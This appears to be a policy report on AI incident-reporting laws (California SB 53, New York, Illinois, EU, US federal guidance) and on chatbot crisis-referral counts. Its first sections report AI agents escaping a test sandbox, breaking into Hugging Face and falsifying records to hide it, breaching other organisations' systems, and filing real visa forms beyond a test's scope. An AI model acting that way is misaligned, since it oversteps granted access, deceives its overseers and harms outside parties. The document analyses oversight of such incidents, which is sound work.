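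The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what such a report could omit about the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the break-in, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. Arnold and Llerena want the agencies that receive these reports to have investigative powers. SB 53 gives the emergency office none, so a follow-up demand has to come from someone else, such as California's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI in September.

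The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain one with a records request. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Members of the public can also report an incident to the office, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send.

Outsiders will have to rely on a yearly summary that the California Office of Emergency Services sends to the legislature and the governor. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. Since SB 53 covers so few companies, readers could often guess who was responsible for an incident, which gives the office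 a reason to leave out details. The first summary could also record no incidents, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company during the year it covers.

Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the office every three months, unless they set a different reasonable schedule and notify the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. SB 53 expressly lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government, but it has no such provision for these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security.

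They also warn that requiring companies to report on their risk assessments, without setting minimum standards for those assessments, rewards companies for doing fewer of them or doing them badly. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

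A developer that fails to report an incident, breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied.

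### Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify?

Three of the four incident types clearly don't fit. Nobody is known to have stolen or altered OpenAI's model weights. The agents did evade OpenAI's control and carry out a cyberattack that no human had ordered. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both, but the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody died or was physically injured.

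The deception clause comes much closer to covering the break-in, because it doesn't require any harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked whether the break-in met each part of the clause. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues reported in late August make concealment much easier to prove. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the unauthorized message board and 700 joined the attack.

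Commentators disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the exception covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill against set targets, not to see whether the agents would deceive their developer.

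The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths. The state could answer that hundreds of agents working together without instructions had shown two of the abilities that the law associates with catastrophe. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so both positions are reasonable. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report, and it has little reason to report when the law is unclear.

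California's officials took the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception clause didn't apply. Snow testified 16 days before the technical reports came out, so the office may have reached its conclusion without knowing about the falsified records. The evidence now available justifies reconsidering the question.

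If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 3, 15 days after the internal alert of July 19. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so the deadline would have guaranteed the state a report but not an earlier disclosure. The law would matter more for a company that preferred to say nothing. Mission Local mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, which became public only when Reuters reported it months later. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that incident either.

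Whether or not the break-in was reportable, the attorney general could still sue for a penalty under other parts of SB 53 if OpenAI promised in its framework to take precautions during internal testing and its staff didn't take them.

### Attempts to widen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had written a tougher bill a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's wording seems to support him, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had risen.

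OpenAI had opposed both bills, but on August 21, 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

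This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. But the definition leaves out an agent that escapes its restrictions and stays inside the developer's network, as OpenAI's agents had been doing before they reached Hugging Face.

The proposal might also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could protect established companies from smaller rivals, but that the rules might be necessary anyway. His objection is weaker while the monitoring duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though a later law could extend it.

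OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended on August 31, and the amendments do not appear to have passed. On September 9 Newsom signed two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover how independent AI auditors are designated and registered. Neither bill adds to the list of incidents that developers must report. The state has until 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, fearing that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards. Newsom then revived parts of SB 1047 by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

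Wiener's position changed during the summer. In July the senator told KQED that SB 53 was still strong but that the work wasn't finished. In early September Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outside experts checking that they did (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026)). The pact would be voluntary and would not change the reporting rules.

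Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. SB 53 doesn't require a regular review of which incidents those companies must report, so the legislature would have to start one itself. Singer and colleagues, who generally favor the law, also conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

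### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 made it largely similar, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

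| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, according to a summary of the bill |
| Mandatory outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

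Summaries of the RAISE Act disagree about when it takes effect. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, but seems to describe the version before the March amendment. Other lawyers give January 1, 2027 for the amended version. The Illinois deadline in the table comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which wrote about the bill before it became law.

New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier than California's 15-day one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the 72 hours can start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, and a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished investigating. New York also requires developers to register and disclose who owns them, but its law covers only models developed or operated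 at least partly in New York and has no protections for whistleblowers.

The shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so an event below California's threshold is below the others too.

The audits in Illinois are a more important addition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to require independent audits of frontier models. An auditor who read a company's logs might find an incident that the company had wrongly decided not to report. But the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

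The European Union's AI Act defines incidents more broadly. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission can also demand documents from these providers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. Arnold and Llerena note that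 the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

### The White House instruction

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had mistakenly filed visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic was testing whether the model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

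The visa applications prompted the first action of the president's task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On October 9, the task force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to act quickly to repair any harm. SB 53 would almost certainly not require Anthropic to report the visa applications, because they injured nobody and no evidence suggests that the model was trying to deceive the company.

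The legal basis of the instruction is unclear. A task force can't create a binding duty for private companies unless Congress has given the government that power, and no federal statute generally requires AI developers to report when their models misbehave. The task force doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for companies that ignore it. Most companies will probably comply because the government buys their products and controls the export of the chips they use, and the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. A company that reports commits a crime if it knowingly makes a materially false statement to federal officials.

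A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The finished process does not appear to be public. The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

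That guidance contains the broadest definition so far. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider caused the behavior, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a web page the agent read, it isn't a control incident but may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

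The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition. The visa applications probably do too, if filing 20 forms with a government department is significant. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Hoefer argues that near-misses are valuable because they can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, rather than just what failed once in an accident.

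Companies that follow the guidance will also keep much better evidence than the short description SB 53 requires. The guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system restarts.

For now, the binding American rule covers very few incidents, and the broad federal rule is voluntary. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative standard if its reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose the federal standard would then break California law if it failed to meet it. But the choice is optional, and a company that wanted to report less would stay with SB 53's own requirements.

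### What a deadline would change

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A deadline would have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had known about the breach for some time before reporting it. If its staff discovered the breach in June, a 15-day rule would have required a report by mid-July at the latest, and a 72-hour rule by the first days of July. If they found it in September while searching old logs, OpenAI could have met either deadline and Australia would still have waited about three months.

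Slow detection caused most of the delay in another of Anthropic's incidents. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline might have shortened the delay by a few days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by two months. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory is therefore more useful than a shorter deadline alone.

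SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to a California agency, but not to tell the victim. Even if the Medicare breach had met the reporting threshold, which it probably didn't, Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI or American officials to volunteer the news. A useful rule for this kind of incident would require the developer to notify the organization its model broke into, much as data-breach laws require companies to notify people whose information they have lost.

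Near-miss reporting could have given the earliest warning of the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's monitoring alert of June 27 had counted as a near-miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by June 30, 11 days before the break-in began. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 12, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. An early report would not have stopped the attack unless officials had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to halt the test. But having to decide what to tell the government about the alert might have led OpenAI's managers to question the advice that the run could continue.

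## What can a yearly count of crisis referrals show?

SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois cover events so rare that a developer may never have one to report. Crisis referrals are much more common. They are notices that point users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a hotline or similar service. California, Oregon and Washington require operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, to disclose how many referrals they issue each year. The first figures are due in 2027.

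A high count of referrals can mean that many users are in distress, that the software detects distress well, or that it often shows hotline numbers to people who are fine. A very low count from a large operator is more informative, because it suggests that the software is failing to detect users in distress.

### Three laws with slightly different counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) came first. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) followed within a few months of each other.

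| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| What triggers a referral | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user expresses ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders |
| How operators must detect it | "Evidence-based methods" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |
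| Where the count goes | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Into a report on a public website | Onto the operator's website and into its app |
| When | Every year from July 1, 2027 | By December 31 each year | No date given |
| First year covered | 2026 | 2026 if read literally, but the law starts in 2027 | 2026 or 2027 |

All three laws require a count for the preceding calendar year. California's first count clearly covers 2026, because operators there have had to make referrals since that January. Washington's operators must publish a count once the law takes effect, but BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) says it is unclear whether they should include referrals from before that date. If so, the first figures could appear in January 2027, six months before California's; otherwise, operators will have nothing to publish until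 2028.

Oregon's wording creates a similar gap. A report posted in 2027 would cover 2026, when no Oregon law required referrals. The first report that must cover a full year under the law is due by December 31, 2028, so a referral from January 2027 could be almost two years old when the public learns of it.

Nobody has a clear duty to check the figures. SB 243 requires California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which gives advice and shares data on prevention, to post what it receives, but doesn't let it inspect an operator's logs. The office could also close, because state law allows the health department to have such an office but doesn't require it (Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1988*, 2026). In Oregon, an early version of the bill would have sent the reports to the state health authority, but the legislature changed this so that operators post their own. *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*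 (Nieubuurt, 2026) put the bill's fiscal impact at "minimal", which makes sense if no agency has to read the reports.

People injured by an operator's violation can sue in all three states, and in California and Oregon they can claim at least $1,000 per violation. But a wrong referral count seldom injures any particular user, so these lawsuits are a weak way to enforce the reporting duty. Washington has a better way, because its legislature made any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, which the attorney general can enforce.

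The different triggers will make the counts hard to compare. If a user in Washington describes starving herself, the operator must refer her and count the referral, but the same message might not qualify in California. Many companies will probably run one detection system everywhere. Unless that system records the reason for each referral, nobody will be able to separate the eating-disorder cases afterwards.

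The state laws also cover different products. California's and Washington's definitions depend on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship with a user, so general assistants such as ChatGPT could fall under both laws. *The Rest of the West* (2026), a comparison from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes Oregon's definition as narrower because it depends on what a chatbot does, such as asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. A missing report could therefore mean the operator thinks the law doesn't apply to its product.

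None of the laws clearly limits the count to residents of the state. One operator might report its national total to California while another reports only referrals of users in California. Since about one in nine Americans lives there, that choice alone could change a figure about ninefold.

California also lets the report include "only" the number of referrals and a description of the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. An operator whose count doubled because its user base doubled can't explain this in the report. It could do so on its own website, but people who download the state's data might never see it.

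At least two later laws include a similar reporting requirement. Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), signed in July, requires operators to send the health department a yearly count for the previous calendar year, starting January 1, 2028. A Rhode Island bill requires yearly reports to the attorney general on how often safety protocols were activated, "and related metrics" (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). Rhode Island's triggers include a wish to hurt other people, so its totals will cover some users who aren't suicidal. Twelve states now require crisis referrals, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Others among the 12 may also require a count.

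### What the count measures

Suppose an operator shows at most one referral per conversation. Its yearly count is then the sum of two groups:

referrals = (at-risk conversations × share detected) + (other conversations × false-alarm rate)

An at-risk conversation is one in which the user really expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other conversations in which the software shows a referral, such as when a student is writing about *Hamlet* or someone jokes about dying of embarrassment.

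Here are two invented operators with the same number of users in danger but software of very different quality.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| At-risk conversations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share detected | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| Correct referrals | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 998 | 1,796 |
| **Reported count** | **2,798** | **2,796** |
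| At-risk conversations missed | 200 | 1,000 |

The published counts differ by only two, so they would not help a parent choose between the services. Yet Operator B misses 800 more people than Operator A, if each at-risk conversation involves a different person. About 64% of Operator A's referrals reach someone at risk, compared with 36% of Operator B's.

The counts match so closely because ordinary conversations outnumber at-risk ones by 499 to 1. If Operator A's detection rate for at-risk conversations fell by ten percentage points, its count would fall by only 200. If its false-alarm rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point, its count would rise by 998. A change in the false-alarm rate therefore affects the total much more than an equal change in the detection rate.

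Readers also can't infer much from a published count about how many conversations involved a user at risk. A service that reports 2,800 referrals from a million conversations might have had no at-risk users and a false-alarm rate of 0.28%, or it might have had 28,000 at-risk conversations, detected a tenth of them and raised no false alarms.

State Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote SB 243, wanted the data to give "a better understanding of the frequency of this problem", according to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*. But to estimate how often users are suicidal from the total, a reader would also need the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and SB 243 doesn't require companies to report either.

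### Repeat notices and growth

Suppose Operator B replaces its software with Operator A's. It then catches 800 more people and cuts its false alarms almost in half, but its count rises only from 2,796 to 2,798, so anyone following the yearly figures would conclude that nothing had changed.

If Operator B improved its detection and its false alarms stayed the same, its count would rise by 29% to 3,596. A newspaper could easily report this as a surge in suicidal users. The count could also reach about the same figure without any improvement if use of the service grew by 29%.

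Repeat notices can change the total even more. None of the three laws defines what counts as one referral, so an operator might show a notice once per conversation, once per day, or after every worrying message. If Operator A showed one after every worrying message, and its flagged conversations averaged three such messages, it would report 8,394 referrals instead of 2,798 while helping the same number of people. The laws also don't specify whether a hotline number in the chatbot's ordinary reply counts, or only a separate notice on the screen.

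### Applying the count to the Raine case

OpenAI has already used a similar count in the Raine case, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

SB 243 wasn't in force when Adam died. If it had been, and if each of those replies had qualified as a crisis referral, he alone would have added more than 100 to OpenAI's yearly count, about the same as a hundred people who each saw one notice and then called a hotline. Some of the replies may not have qualified, because advice to talk to a trusted friend isn't a referral to a crisis service.

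The same number can support opposite arguments. OpenAI presents it as evidence that ChatGPT tried to help. It could also show that the software repeatedly detected a crisis while the company had no effective plan for someone who kept talking after the first few notices. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis-care organization, told the Assembly Committee on Health that the family in what appears to be the same case alleges the chatbot "failed to direct him to human support". A jury will need the full conversations to decide between these descriptions.

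OpenAI's figure is more useful when compared with the 377 flagged messages in the parents' complaint. If the figure is only a little over 100, most of those messages may have received no advice to seek help. This is only a suspicion, because the two sides may have counted different things, but it shows why a report should include detections as well as referrals.

A referral count also leaves out the harmful replies at the center of the Raines' case. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol to prevent such replies, but it doesn't require them to count the times the protocol fails. That count would measure danger much more directly than the number of hotline notices does.

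### OpenAI's own estimate

OpenAI has also estimated from its own data that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to an analysis quoted by the Assembly Committee on Health.

This estimate has two advantages over a referral count. It counts people instead of notices, and anyone who knows ChatGPT's weekly user count can turn it into a rate. It also covers a danger that the three laws mostly leave out. The same analysis cites reports from psychiatrists of dozens of patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Someone who believes that ChatGPT passes on messages from the dead may never mention suicide or self-harm, and none of the laws would then require a referral. An operator could therefore report a low count even if many of its users were developing delusions.

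But OpenAI chose the definitions, and outsiders can't check how well its software recognizes mania. The company has no duty to repeat the estimate, so it could stop publishing if the number rose. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because it would count many people more than once. A legal duty to publish such estimates every year, with a fixed method, would be more useful than the referral count.

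### Why the count is still worth having

To report a total, an operator has to keep a log of its referrals, and some operators may never have counted them before. BakerHostetler advised companies in April 2026 to start building the systems to collect this data. An attorney general can then demand the log, and a bereaved family can request it in discovery. It would probably contain dates, and perhaps the account and the message that triggered each notice, so they could learn much more from it than from the published total.

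A very low total can also expose a failure. The number of at-risk people an operator detected can't be larger than its number of referrals, as long as it refers everyone it detects. Suppose surveys suggest that a service had about 2,000 at-risk conversations in a year, and its operator reports 40 referrals. Even if every one of those was correct, the software caught at most 2% of the people it should have caught. (A high total gives no such reassurance, because false alarms could account for most of it.)

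A count of zero referrals for a popular chatbot would be hard to believe. Nieubuurt cites an October 2025 survey in which one in four young American adults reported using chatbots "as a friend". Some of them will have mentioned suicidal thoughts. An operator that reports no referrals has either failed to detect those messages or failed to count its referrals, and either would be a good reason for an attorney general to send a subpoena.

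Comparing one operator's figures over several years is more reliable than comparing two operators. If a company keeps the same software and the same rule for repeat notices, neither can explain a change in its count, though growth still can. Operators must also describe their protocols, which may help readers notice when the method has changed. But yearly totals are too coarse to show short failures. If detection stopped for a month, the total would fall by about 8%, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

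Investigators can also check the published count. None of the three laws requires an official to swear to the figure, but an attorney general can demand the log and question the person who compiled the total under oath. A company that published 50,000 referrals but logged 5,000 would have to explain the difference. A company that gave different totals to different states would also have to explain why. The laws' different triggers could account for the discrepancy, or the company could have changed its method to get a better number.

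### What would make the count informative

Companies already have most of the missing information or could collect it fairly easily, but some of it would require closer surveillance of people who are already vulnerable.

| Addition to the report | What it would show | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Total users and conversations | The rate of referrals, so that growth no longer looks like a crisis | Almost none |
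| Number of different people referred | Whether 100 referrals went to 100 people or to one | The operator has to link notices to accounts |
| Repeat referrals | How many people stay in distress after the first notice | The operator keeps a history of each person's crises, which could leak |
| Measured detection and false-alarm rates | How many at-risk people the software misses | Reviewers read private conversations, most of them harmless |
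| What happened afterwards | Whether referrals help | The operator follows people after the conversation ends |

The first addition, the operator's total number of conversations, should be uncontroversial. It would let readers calculate referrals per million conversations, but it wouldn't distinguish Operator A from Operator B, because they had the same number of conversations.

A yearly count of crisis referrals can show how many at-risk conversations the software missed only if the operator also measures the software's detection rate, which is expensive. Clinicians could read a random sample of conversations and compare their judgments with the software's. But if 0.2% of conversations are at risk, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 20 of them. If the software caught 18 of those 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Finding 500 at-risk conversations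 would require reading about 250,000, nearly all from people who had no reason to expect a clinician to read them.

Two other methods would require reading fewer real conversations. Reviewers could concentrate on conversations flagged by a deliberately oversensitive program, then read a small random sample of the rest to estimate what the program missed. Clinicians could also write test conversations, so that no one would need to read those of real users. But people in distress are often vague or sarcastic, or use slang that a clinician wouldn't think of, so software may do better in the test than in use. An operator could publish results from both methods.

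Outcomes are even harder to measure. An operator can record whether someone tapped a link to 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline, but not whether the person called from another phone or whether the call helped. To find out, it would have to match its records with the hotline's, and people might stop calling if they thought a technology company would hear about it. A careful study with volunteers would be a better way to learn whether referrals work than a yearly duty to track everyone. The FTC may already hold some evidence, because its 2025 orders covered companies' own tests of referrals, but it has published none.

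Counts from small operators could also reveal who received referrals. If the operator of a chatbot with a few hundred users reports that three people received repeat referrals, friends may be able to guess who they are. To reduce this risk, statistical agencies often publish "fewer than 10" instead of the exact number, and the states could do the same.

### A fuller report that California did not adopt

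In 2026 Assemblymember Gail Pellerin proposed AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, with Didi Hirsch as its sponsor. The bill text on GovBuddy's tracking page, *AB 1988* (2026), would have required operators to look for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to judge these statements in context, not by keywords alone.

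After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and explained how to reach the 988 crisis line. After a second one within 72 hours, it would have stopped replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. Depending on the operator's policy, the moderator could have ended the pause, closed the account or contacted the authorities, and would have had to record why.

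From 2028, operators would have reported three things to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year:

- all the credible crisis expressions they had detected
- the length and conditions of each pause
- any action they took in response to a pause.

The bill would have fixed some of the problems with the referral count. Because a pause required a second statement within three days, the number of pauses would have roughly indicated how many people stayed in distress after the first warning. The record of actions would have shown whether moderators usually intervened or just switched the chatbot back on. But, as with the FTC's monitoring questions, a careless operator would have had less to report than a careful one. The bill also didn't require operators to report the number of users or conversations.

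It would also have intruded more on privacy. Employees or contractors would have had to read people's most private messages, and a report on every detected statement could reveal a lot even without names. The CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the bill unless it was amended, partly because of the privacy risks. It also argued that such detailed rules could stop companies from adapting to new guidance. Cable and broadband companies complained that the bill covered too many low-risk products. Pellerin acknowledged to the Assembly Committee on Health that the definition of a crisis expression might be too broad.

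AB 1988 passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May. A Senate committee scheduled three hearings in June, and Pellerin asked it to cancel each one. The legislature's session ended on August 31, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and the bill does not appear to have become law.

Governor Newsom did sign another of Padilla's bills, SB 1119, on September 10. Its main chapter is called "Adam's Law". *SB 1119* (2026), as posted on GovBuddy, leaves the referral count unchanged but adds other sources of evidence about children. From July 2027, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a parent or help the child connect directly to a crisis line. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent, or if it knows that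 a child died or seriously self-harmed because of those conversations. The evidence would then be less likely to have been deleted by the time a family sues.

SB 1119 also requires independent audits, which must describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. For a chatbot that children can use, the tests should cover its crisis referrals, so an auditor could see the detection rate, which the yearly count omits. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. Operators of existing chatbots have until January 1, 2029, to complete their first audit, and those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

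## What have older mandatory counts achieved?

Most reporting duties for AI developers are too new to have produced figures. Governments have collected similar reports from carmakers and internet companies for years, and four of these schemes have run long enough to judge. They cover crashes of automated vehicles, human takeovers of self-driving test cars, child sexual abuse material online, and complaints about illegal posts in Germany.

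Individual reports have generally been more useful than the totals. A few crash reports led to an investigation covering 2.4 million Teslas. But politicians and journalists spent months misreading a surge in the number of AI-related abuse reports, most of which were false alarms.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in vehicles such as Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible.

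NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian. Makers of automated driving systems must also report tow-aways and some cases of property damage. These criteria leave little room for dispute, unlike SB 53's requirement that an AI incident show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

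The reporting scheme is cheap. In *Supporting Statements Part A*, NHTSA's case for continuing to collect the reports, Roach (2026) expects about 3,700 Level 2 crashes and 5,400 crashes of automated driving systems a year. Each report takes a company about two hours, which adds up to roughly $2.4 million a year in staff time, or $22,000 per company. NHTSA's staff can screen most reports in 15 minutes.

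In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could detect when glare, fog or dust had reduced its cameras' view. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists reports under the order as the reason for opening the case. The agency acted after only four crashes, one of which had killed a pedestrian. The older federal system would probably have missed the pattern. Roach explains that it collected reports only every three months, only after someone had alleged a defect, and without identifying cars that had automated systems.

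The totals are harder to use because manufacturers differ in how they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that companies with better data connections may report more crashes for this reason. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance in the agency's first figures, published in June 2022, but that share alone doesn't show that its system was unusually dangerous.

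The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo publishes its mileage, which lets researchers calculate a rate for its robotaxis.

In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. According to Roach, the shorter deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. This is relevant to the choice between 72 hours and 15 days for AI incidents, because a very short deadline is worth the burden only if someone in government is ready to act on the report.

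The amendment also removed some crashes from the count. For example, a company generally no longer has to report that another car bumped its robotaxi if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less. Anyone comparing the 2024 and 2026 totals could mistake this change for an improvement in safety, although NHTSA publishes the two periods in separate files.

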